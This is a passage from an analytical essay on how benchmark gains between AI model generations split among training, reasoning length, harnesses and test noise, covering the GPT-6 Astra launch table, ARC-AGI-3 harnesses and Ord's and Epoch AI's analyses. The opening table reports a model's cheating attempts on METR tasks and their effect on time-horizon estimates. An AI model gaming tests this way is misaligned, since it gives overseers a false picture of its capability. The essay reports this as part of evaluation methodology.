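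| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Two testers using the same tasks and grading rule could therefore get different horizons for Sol if they phrased the instructions differently.

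### The launch table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of Astra has about 40 rows of scores, most of which also include a score for Sol. The table below shows nine of those rows, with details of the test conditions from the footnotes.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Difference | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 | Astra's scaffold had two changed settings |
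| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 | A limit of 300 turns lowered Sol's score |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% | 21.5 | No footnote |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 | Neither model had the usual six-hour limit |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 6.9 | Only tasks that work without internet access |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 | Astra had extra instructions |
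| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 60.6% | 64.5% | 3.9 | Astra had extra instructions |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | No footnote |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 | No footnote |

In all the rows, each score is the best at any effort level, and OpenAI ran its models in its research environment or through its API, where the system prompts and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT.

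On FrontierCode, a software benchmark, Astra had extra instructions to avoid needless test files and unrelated clean-up, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. Their stated goal was "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI took them from a similar passage in Codex and says it didn't optimise them for the benchmark. But the footnote applies only to Astra's scores. If the graders reward tidy code, the instructions could account for some of the 3.9 and 5.8 points, and running Sol with the same instructions would show how much.

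The last row comes from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, whose index combines many tests and can stay flat even when individual results change a lot. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra's hallucination rate on one of Artificial Analysis's tests fell from 92% to 51%. Its rating for long pieces of office work rose by about 80 points on an Elo scale, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. Its rating on another set of economically valuable tasks fell by about as much, and it also did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. The measured gain from Sol to Astra can therefore be 92 points, 0.3 points or a loss, depending on the test.

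Some of the other footnotes affect comparisons between generations of Anthropic's models. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%. When Anthropic's service blocked Fable 5.1 from answering, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5, so the 58.1% partly reflects another model's answers. On ExploitGym, the scores labelled Fable come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards.

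### ARC-AGI-3 in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it depends on how efficiently the model solves a level as well as whether it solves it. OpenAI's table gives Sol a score of 7.8%, but in plain-text copies the footnote mark runs into the number and makes it look like 17.8%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Sol at 7.78%.

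Sol's 7.8% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again after each action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

In July 2026, OpenAI changed both settings without changing Sol's weights. It kept Sol's reasoning between actions and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one-sixth as many output tokens. Sol no longer had to reinterpret the game at every turn, so it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

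ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, unpublished set of games. It used its standard harness and a second one, the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level. At max effort, the run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
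|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The 92-point gain in the launch table therefore comes from comparing Sol in one harness with Astra in the other. The Next Web, which had repeated that comparison in its launch coverage, gives scores of 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra in the same harness. Astra's gain over Sol is then 54.9 points, and changing Astra's harness added the other 37.2.

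That split depends on the order of the changes, as in the first section's world C. To start with the harness instead, an analyst would need Sol's Provider Adapter score on the unpublished games. Two rough guesses are possible:

- Sol might score the same 38.3% as on the public games. The harness would then add 30.5 points and the new model 61.6.
- The two settings might multiply Sol's score by the same factor as on the public games, about 2.9. Sol would then score about 22%, the harness would add about 15 points and the new model about 77.

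The new model accounts for at least 55 of the 92 points under either guess. The guesses are crude because the two sets of games differ in difficulty, but the like-for-like gain is too large for the harness to be the main explanation. The comparison also doesn't show what improved inside Astra, because its base model and RL both changed.

The same table shows how the scaffold can distort estimates of other causes. Raising Astra's effort from low to max adds 45.2 points in the standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. The measured benefit of longer reasoning can therefore be large or almost zero on the same games with the same weights. One reason is that Astra already scores 98.0% at low effort in the Provider Adapter, which leaves little room for improvement. Another may be that a model that loses its reasoning after each action has to redo that work, and more effort helps it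 do so.

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high at the "none" effort level as at low effort. Users can't select "none" for Astra, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the odd result. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may have contributed, but a gap of almost 18 points would be large for chance alone.

### Old and new software flaws

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, so the test can't measure further improvement. Older flaws may also have appeared in a model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. All 20 date from June to August 2026.

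On the new version, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorisation of some of the older flaws could explain the drops, but the new test may also be harder. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full attack under the test's rules, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

A limit of 300 turns also lowered Sol's score. OpenAI calls the 5.5% "an artifact" of that limit, which customers wouldn't face, and says that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Using that figure reduces Astra's lead from 33.5 points to 27.5, and its score from 7.1 times Sol's to 3.4 times. But 11.5% may be too high, because according to The Next Web it reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol. A customer's score may have fallen between the two figures.

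OpenAI removed a six-hour limit on ExploitGym and found that this made little difference, because both models usually finished sooner. A limit lowers a score only if the model reaches it. An old model that needs 400 turns for a task fails under a 300-turn limit, while a successor that needs 200 isn't affected. Part of the measured gain then comes from needing fewer turns. That is a real improvement, but this part of the gain would disappear for a user willing to let the old model run longer.

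With only 20 flaws, a few can decide the result. Astra's 39.0% equals 7.8 successful attacks, compared with 1.1 or 2.3 for Sol. Astra's lead is too large to dismiss, but its exact size would probably change with another 20 flaws.

### Best scores and revised scores

Reporting a model's best score across effort levels inflates the result slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose a model's true score is 70 at each of six effort levels, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best of the six will average about 72.5, while the best of three would average about 71.7. A new model can therefore appear to gain about a point without being any better if it has more effort levels than the old one or its developer runs it more often.

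The ARC-AGI-3 result may include a small effect of this kind. The Next Web reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, ARC Prize's figure for max effort. The published 99.9% is its figure for high effort. More reasoning is unlikely to have made Astra worse at these games, so the difference is probably noise.

Other scores changed after the launch. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra by the original figures and 4.7 times as often by the revised ones. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its "best estimate of available model performance". It later restored Astra's 4.2% figure.

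Two copies of the table also differ on Claude Fable 5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4. One gives 87.8%, the same as for Fable 5.1, while OpenAI gives 90.2% in the other. Anthropic's newer model therefore either matched Fable 5 on this test or scored 2.4 points lower, depending on the copy. Both figures are consistent with a set of 41 problems, in which case the difference would be a single problem.

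According to The Next Web, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. That much noise is enough to explain the differences of 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 0.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, but not the 54.9 points on ARC-AGI-3. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy are more critical of such revisions, and use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

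### Noise from seeds and settings

Even with the same scaffold and effort level, a model's score varies from run to run because the model chooses each token partly at random. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, the temperature controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens, and a setting called top-p excludes the least likely ones.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of individual test settings on nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. It used three maths tests, including the 30-problem AIME 2024.

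| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Seed | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points over 20 runs |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p | Up to 8 points |
| Computers used for the test | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |

Arithmetic explains why the seed matters so much on a short test. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, the standard deviation of a single run is

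√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 8.4 points

and the standard deviation of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or about 12 points. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces that to about 3.7. A real gain of 5 points would be invisible in single runs and still uncertain after ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

Published results often came from different test settings. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs on AIME 2024 for the small models it distilled from R1, but the reported scores for two Oat-Zero models came from a single run. Most of the models could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the Oat-Zero models were limited to 3,000.

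Hochlehnert and colleagues retested, under the same conditions, several models that other developers had made by running further RL on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Many scored well below their published results, and their gains over the starting model were within the range that its scores varied by chance. A reader of the original reports would have credited RL with improvements that a different seed could also have produced.

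The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating R1, which left less for RL to add, so this result doesn't show that RL fails in general. RL brought larger gains on ordinary base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, although the resulting models often still did worse than the instruction-tuned versions. One project, OpenReasoner-Zero, did consistently well. The RL-trained models did much worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests that some developers had tuned them too closely to the 2024 problems.

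Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models do best at different temperatures, so testing them all at the same temperature can favour some over others. They recommend finding the best setting for each model and comparing the results.

### Common and native scaffolds

The same disagreement exists over scaffolds, where it matters more. OpenAI objects to common scaffolds because they can delete a model's earlier reasoning during a task. Its models are trained to keep that reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. Deleting it therefore tests a model under conditions that were absent from its training and that users of those products don't encounter. OpenAI recommends testing with its own products' settings instead.

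ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping its standard harness. All models get the same minimal interface, so their scores are comparable across developers. The harness also supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with that information alone.

A shared scaffold can still favour one developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, part of Claude Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface (30.2% against 7.8%).

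Native scaffolds carry the opposite risk, because a developer can build one around the test. The Next Web reports that Nvidia's scaffold took Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks developers may use general settings that are open to all API users, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", but may not use a scaffold that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

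OpenAI's practice suggests that both kinds of test are useful. To compare Astra's misbehaviour with that of Claude models, OpenAI used a generic scaffold "for a fair comparison" and left out the protections that Codex users normally have. It acknowledged that error rates in Codex may differ.

ARC Prize now reports results from both its native and standard harnesses, labeled separately. This is the best answer to the objection, since buyers can look at the native result and researchers at the standard one. But attributing a gain between generations requires both results for the older model too. ARC Prize has published both for Astra, but only the standard result for Sol.

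A native scaffold can also change along with the model. With Astra, OpenAI enabled Codex to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session instead of relying on repeated summaries. It also updated Codex to make computer use faster, and reports that tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, now take a little over half as long as they did with Sol. That figure combines the effects of the new model and the new software. Running Sol in the updated Codex would show how much of the time saving depends on Astra.

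## Published attempts to split the gains

Few analysts have put numbers on how much of a gain came from training and how much from longer reasoning. The two best-known attempts both compare the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The older model is an ordinary chat model and only the newer one is a reasoning model, so the pair doesn't show a gain between two reasoning generations. The pair is useful because users can turn off 3.7's extended thinking or give it a budget, such as 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, so the same weights have scores at several reasoning lengths.

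### Two analyses of the same scores

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI expressed the gain as a compute-equivalent gain. Their method has four steps:

1. Plot the benchmark scores of models from one family against their pretraining compute, and fit an S-shaped curve.
2. Read off the curve how much pretraining compute would produce the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that amount by the pretraining compute of the older model.
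4. Do the same for the reasoning model with thinking off. Dividing the gain with thinking by the gain without it leaves the part due to thinking.

For o1 and GPT-4o, the compute-equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9. For the Claude pair, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The last step split the gain roughly evenly between reasoning training and longer reasoning. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

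Ord plotted scores from the same Epoch AI data against the average number of output tokens. On a logarithmic token scale, 3.7's results lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points. Ord extended the line down to the average length of 3.5's answers. He attributes the gap between the line and 3.5's actual score at that length to RL, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

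| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Total | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest) | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

### Why the answers differ

With thinking off, 3.7 still writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty but attribute the whole gain with thinking off to training. Ord attributes the effect of the extra tokens to longer reasoning.

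In Ord's MATH figures, the longest reasoning was about 30 times the length of 3.5's answers and added 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length (28 / log₁₀ 30). At that rate, doubling or tripling the length adds 6 to 9 points. If those points count as training, the contribution of training rises from 6 points to between 12 and 15, and the contribution of longer reasoning falls from 28 points to between 19 and 22. The share from longer reasoning then falls from 82% to between 56% and 66%.

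The two analyses also divide different quantities, percentage points for Ord and multiples of compute for Ho and Berg. On a standard S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, going from 10% to 20% takes twice as many doublings of compute as going from 50% to 60%, so if the second step requires 3 times the compute, the first requires 9 times. Ord would weight the two steps equally, while Ho and Berg would give the first more weight.

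### Testing the assumptions

Both analyses assume, based on Anthropic's wording, that 3.7 is 3.5 with reasoning training. If Anthropic also improved the model in ways unrelated to reasoning, Ord's equal-length gap includes those improvements and overstates the effect of RL. Ord notes that this would only strengthen his conclusion. In Ho and Berg's analysis, the same error would inflate both the total gain and the part credited to training.

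An ordinary upgrade could account for much of a reasoning model's gain over its predecessor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 1.81 in June 2024 to 1.97 in October without becoming a reasoning model. Four months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 2.22 with a 64,000-token budget. Another ordinary upgrade as large as the first would explain 0.16 of that 0.25 gain, or almost two-thirds. Ord found only small gaps at equal length on his three maths and science tests, which makes such a large upgrade unlikely on those tests, but the capability number covers many other subjects.

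Ho and Berg's curve may be too steep. Later models in a family usually have better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes the whole improvement in score to compute. A given rise in score then translates into too small a multiple of compute, so the method may underestimate the gain from reasoning. The multiple also varies by test. For 3.7 with the 64,000-token budget, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

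Ord has to extend the line below the length of 3.7's shortest answers. If the true curve flattens there, 3.7 would do better at 3.5's length than the line implies, and Ord's figure for RL would be too low. In the extreme case, 3.7 would keep its full thinking-off score at that length. RL would then account for the 12 to 15 points calculated above, and longer reasoning would still account for most of the MATH gain. Ord's figure could also be too high, because a model trained to write long answers might do badly when stopped early. Ord acknowledges that a straight line exaggerates the split on Mock AIME, where scores start near zero, but found that longer reasoning still contributed much more than RL with any S-shaped curve.

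The assumption that the two parts are separate is the hardest to defend. Ord himself writes that RL taught the model to make productive use of long reasoning. The 28 points therefore depended on both the training and the tokens, as in world C of the first section. The missing measurement is the score that 3.5 would reach with 30 times as many tokens.

If 3.5 would gain nothing from longer reasoning, taking away the RL would remove all 34 points of the gain, and taking away the longer reasoning would remove 28. The averaging rule from the first section then credits RL with (6 + 34) / 2 = 20 points and longer reasoning with (0 + 28) / 2 = 14. If 3.5 would instead gain 10 points from longer reasoning, the rule credits RL with 15 and longer reasoning with 19.

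| How to divide the 34 points on MATH | RL or other training | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's equal-length comparison | 6 | 28 |
| All of the thinking-off gain counted as training | 12–15 | 19–22 |
| Averaging rule, if 3.5 gains nothing from more tokens | 20 | 14 |
| Averaging rule, if 3.5 gains 10 points from more tokens | 15 | 19 |

Shen and colleagues ran chess experiments that hint at what the missing measurement might show. They scored models on a single attempt and on 16 attempts, counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL raised the single-attempt score substantially, but for the larger networks the 16-attempt score stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Using more computation thus gave the pre-RL models much of the improvement that RL later gave them, provided that something could pick out the right answer. On hard puzzles, however, RL also brought out correct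 moves that the earlier model had almost never tried. The experiments used repeated attempts, not longer chains of reasoning, so they don't supply the missing score for 3.5.

Ord's 82% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of the gain would disappear if 3.7 had to answer as briefly as 3.5. It doesn't follow that Anthropic could have gotten 82% of the gain without the RL.

### What further RL adds

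Ord next estimated how much a developer gains by scaling up RL. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, each showing AIME scores over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute. Scaling inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Scaling RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

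At that rate, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold. Ord concludes that using ten times as much RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens.

He also estimates how much RL compute would have to increase to match a jump such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

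Scaling RL was still compute-efficient at first because RL started so small. If it rose from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute between o1 and o3, total training compute grew by only about 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord saw room for about two more tenfold increases and expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

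Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence on RL is limited. The slopes come from a few points on charts, and better RL methods can change them. It cited an experiment, using much less compute, in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If the slope on the o1 chart doubled, RL would need about 100 times as much compute to go from 20% to 80%, the same as inference, instead of 10,000 times.

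The o1 training chart also doesn't show how long the model reasoned at each point. If its reasoning grew longer during RL, some of the 16.5 points per tenfold increase came from the extra tokens, and the effect of RL at equal length was even smaller.

Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's account. It agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve, longer reasoning often takes less compute than more RL, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by enabling longer outputs. But it adds that some of those new tasks were beyond the earlier model at any length. RL and length produced the gain on these tasks together, so comparing the models at equal length gives no natural way to divide it. Epoch AI also disputes how long the extra cost lasts, estimating very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

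### Longer reasoning or larger tasks

A model may use more tokens because it is doing larger tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that analysts should compare a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an old model does one-hour tasks for $5 and a new one does eight-hour tasks for $40. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but if a person charges $50 an hour, both models cost a tenth as much as the person. On Greenblatt's definition, none of this gain comes from inference scaling. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind.

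This objection does little to weaken the 82% figure, because both Claude models attempted the same MATH problems. It matters more for conclusions about agents that work for hours, where newer models also attempt longer tasks.

Ord replied with cost curves based on METR's tests. He had expected each model with more RL to be cheaper than its predecessor at every task length, but the curves for most of OpenAI's models cross, so a newer model is cheaper for some lengths and more expensive for others. Greenblatt answered that these curves show what happens when a tester cuts off a long run early. A model that leaves an essential step until late in its budget scores poorly at low cost, even if it could have worked more cheaply when told to. Ord accepted this point. The crossing curves therefore don't show that newer models are less efficient on short tasks.

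### Why the method fails for later generations

Ord's method requires both a reasoning model and the model it was trained from. If it were applied to two successive reasoning models, the equal-length gap, which he calls the "RL boost", would also include gains from a better base model, mid-training or any other change. Ord warned of this inflation and therefore left later generations to researchers inside the companies.

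In his later paper, Ord nevertheless cites two generational gaps as support for his estimate of RL's effect. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and the software test SWE-bench. Ord says the second gap would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so the gap can't confirm his estimate.

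The threefold saving could also have several causes. If a better base model or better mid-training saved a factor of 1.7 and RL saved another 1.7, the total would be about 3. Crediting all of it to RL would then double the estimate of RL's contribution on a logarithmic scale. As long as the other changes helped, the gap between generations at equal length is an upper estimate of what RL added at that length.

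### Estimates from many models at once

Statistical studies avoid choosing a single pair. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They then related capability to training compute F:

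C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute with the same training recipe. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. The remainder, b, covers everything else.

For the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, equivalent to cutting the training compute needed for the same capability by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 each year. Total capability rose by about 0.55 a year, so b accounts for a little over half. This separates training compute from everything else, but doesn't separate pretraining from RL. Since F leaves out the compute used to answer questions, any benefit from longer reasoning also counts towards b and looks like algorithmic progress.

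*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain. It also argues that the simple version of the approach is misspecified, because better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones.

The published capability numbers give a rough compute-equivalent gain for each step, exp(ΔC / k), where ΔC is the rise in capability. The last column shows the effect of using the highest and lowest Llama slopes, 0.20 and 0.12.

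| Step | Rise in capability | Compute-equivalent gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (high effort) | 0.51 | 21 | 13–70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) to 3.7 (64,000 tokens) | 0.25 | 4.4 | 3.5–8 |
| o1 to o3 (both high effort) | 0.23 | 3.9 | 3.2–6.8 |
| o3 to GPT-5 (both high effort) | 0.14 | 2.3 | 2.0–3.2 |

Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10 is higher than the Claude figure, partly because they used tests on which reasoning helps a lot. The choice of slope alone changes the figure for o1 fivefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them nearly tenfold, and that most of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

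Another approach is to compare trends over time. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same capability measure, had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The 8-point difference overstates the contribution of reasoning if developers reserve their best bases for reasoning models, because the non-reasoning trend then understates what better bases contribute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also notes that inference compute, RL and the use of reasoning tokens all increased within the same few months, so the timing can't separate their effects.

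*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the scores of pretrained models with near-best scores of post-trained models at the same compute. The gap varies by task, so attributing a single share of the gains to post-training would be misleading. Comparing ordinary pretrained models with the best post-trained ones also widens the gap, because the best results reflect selection as well as training.

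### What a compute-equivalent gain depends on

Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular innovations. They removed innovations one at a time from small language models and measured how much more compute each model then needed.

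The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9. Separate estimates can therefore add up to more than the whole, as in world C, but here this happens because the improvements partly replace one another. Ho and Berg's division of one multiple by another doesn't remove this problem, because it measures the gain from thinking after reasoning training, which may differ from the gain before it.

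Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest gain depended on scale. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023, they could account for a total reduction in compute by a factor of 3,360. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

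The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In their calculation, the efficiency advantage of a series of growing modern models over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year. The same models' advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so measured against that baseline the rate of progress is zero.

Gundlach and colleagues exclude reasoning and RL, so their percentages don't apply to reasoning generations, but the same difficulty probably applies. In the chess experiments, performance rose more steeply with RL on networks that had more pretraining. If that holds for commercial models, the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg measured on 2024 models would be larger on a stronger base model. A developer that improved its base model but kept the same RL recipe would then appear to have improved its RL.

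### Three generations in one scaffold

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) splits the gains between successive reasoning models. The team, led from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks with the same scaffold, prompts and token budgets. Each model could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and 5 to 30 million tokens in total per attempt, depending on the benchmark.

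The team divided the gains into three parts and added an earlier set of 71 hacking tasks, which covered a different group of models:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. It rose with newer generations on all six benchmarks, often most on the harder tasks.
- **Reliability** is how often a model solves the tasks within its reach. It rose on every benchmark except HealthBench.
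- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a model needs for those tasks. It improved on four benchmarks but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

The models had the same reasoning budgets, so larger budgets can't explain these gains, but the size of the gains still depended on the budget. On FrontierMath, where the result rests on only 12 problems, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. A test with a small budget would therefore have understated the generational gain, and no single figure such as Ord's threefold saving describes the difference between the curves.

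The three parts describe how the models improved but don't identify the cause. A better base model, more RL or better RL tasks could each extend a model's reach. Newer models also use more compute for the same token budget if they are larger. McFadyen and colleagues removed the differences in tools and scaffold that affect launch tables, but the base model and the RL still changed together.

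## Comparisons that hold most things fixed

Testing one model at several effort settings holds the most fixed. The weights are the same throughout, so neither the base model nor the RL can explain a difference between the scores, and a careful tester also keeps the tools and scaffold the same. This isolates the effect of reasoning length, apart from side effects such as Claude making fewer tool calls at low effort. But the result applies only to those weights, so it is no evidence about what caused the gain between generations. For example, running GPT-6 Astra at every effort level shows how much it gains from longer reasoning, but not what GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored with Astra's base model or RL.

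Comparisons between models with different weights hold less fixed, but some of them more closely resemble the change from one generation to the next. The table ranks the main kinds by how much they hold fixed.

| Rank | Comparison | What stays fixed | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model at several effort settings | All training | The effect of reasoning length on those weights | The step between generations |
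| 2 | Checkpoints of one RL run, such as Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think | Base model, earlier post-training, RL tasks | The effect of more RL, including any change in length that it causes | The effect at equal length, or on another base |
| 3 | RL and fine-tuning from one base on the same data | Base model, training problems | The effect of the training method | Whether larger models behave the same way |
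| 4 | DeepSeek-R1 and R1-0528 | Base model | The joint effect of new post-training and longer reasoning | How to divide that effect |
| 5 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Amount of pretraining compute, on xAI's word | What follows if the claim is true | The base model, RL tasks, tools and length |

OpenAI's o1-to-o3 chart is one of the less controlled comparisons, because RL compute and reasoning length both rose tenfold and the base model is uncertain. The comparison between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 is also less controlled, because analysts only inferred from Anthropic's wording that the two models share a base.

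### From DeepSeek-R1 to R1-0528

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and replaced it with R1-0528 at the end of May. In its model card (the description published with the weights, reproduced on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528* page), DeepSeek attributes the improvement to more computing power and "algorithmic optimization mechanisms" in post-training.

The two versions almost certainly share a base. NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528* page lists it as DeepSeek-V3-Base, and DeepSeek's Chinese-language announcement said the update still used the V3 base from December 2024. The 685 billion parameters sometimes reported for the new version include a 14-billion-parameter add-on for predicting several tokens at once, which V3 already had. The figure therefore doesn't imply a different network, although one newsletter article, *deepseek r1s update leads all open models*, calls it an upgrade.

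The model card gives these scores:

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (maths contest) | 41.7% | 79.4% | +37.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 71.6% | +18.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% | +17.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 81.0% | +9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 49.2% | 57.6% | +8.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.9% | 93.4% | +0.5 |
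| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 27.8% | −2.3 |

These results show that a developer can produce a gain as large as many of those between named generations without new pretraining. A jump of almost 38 points on HMMT is therefore no evidence of a new base model when the developer doesn't disclose whether there is one.

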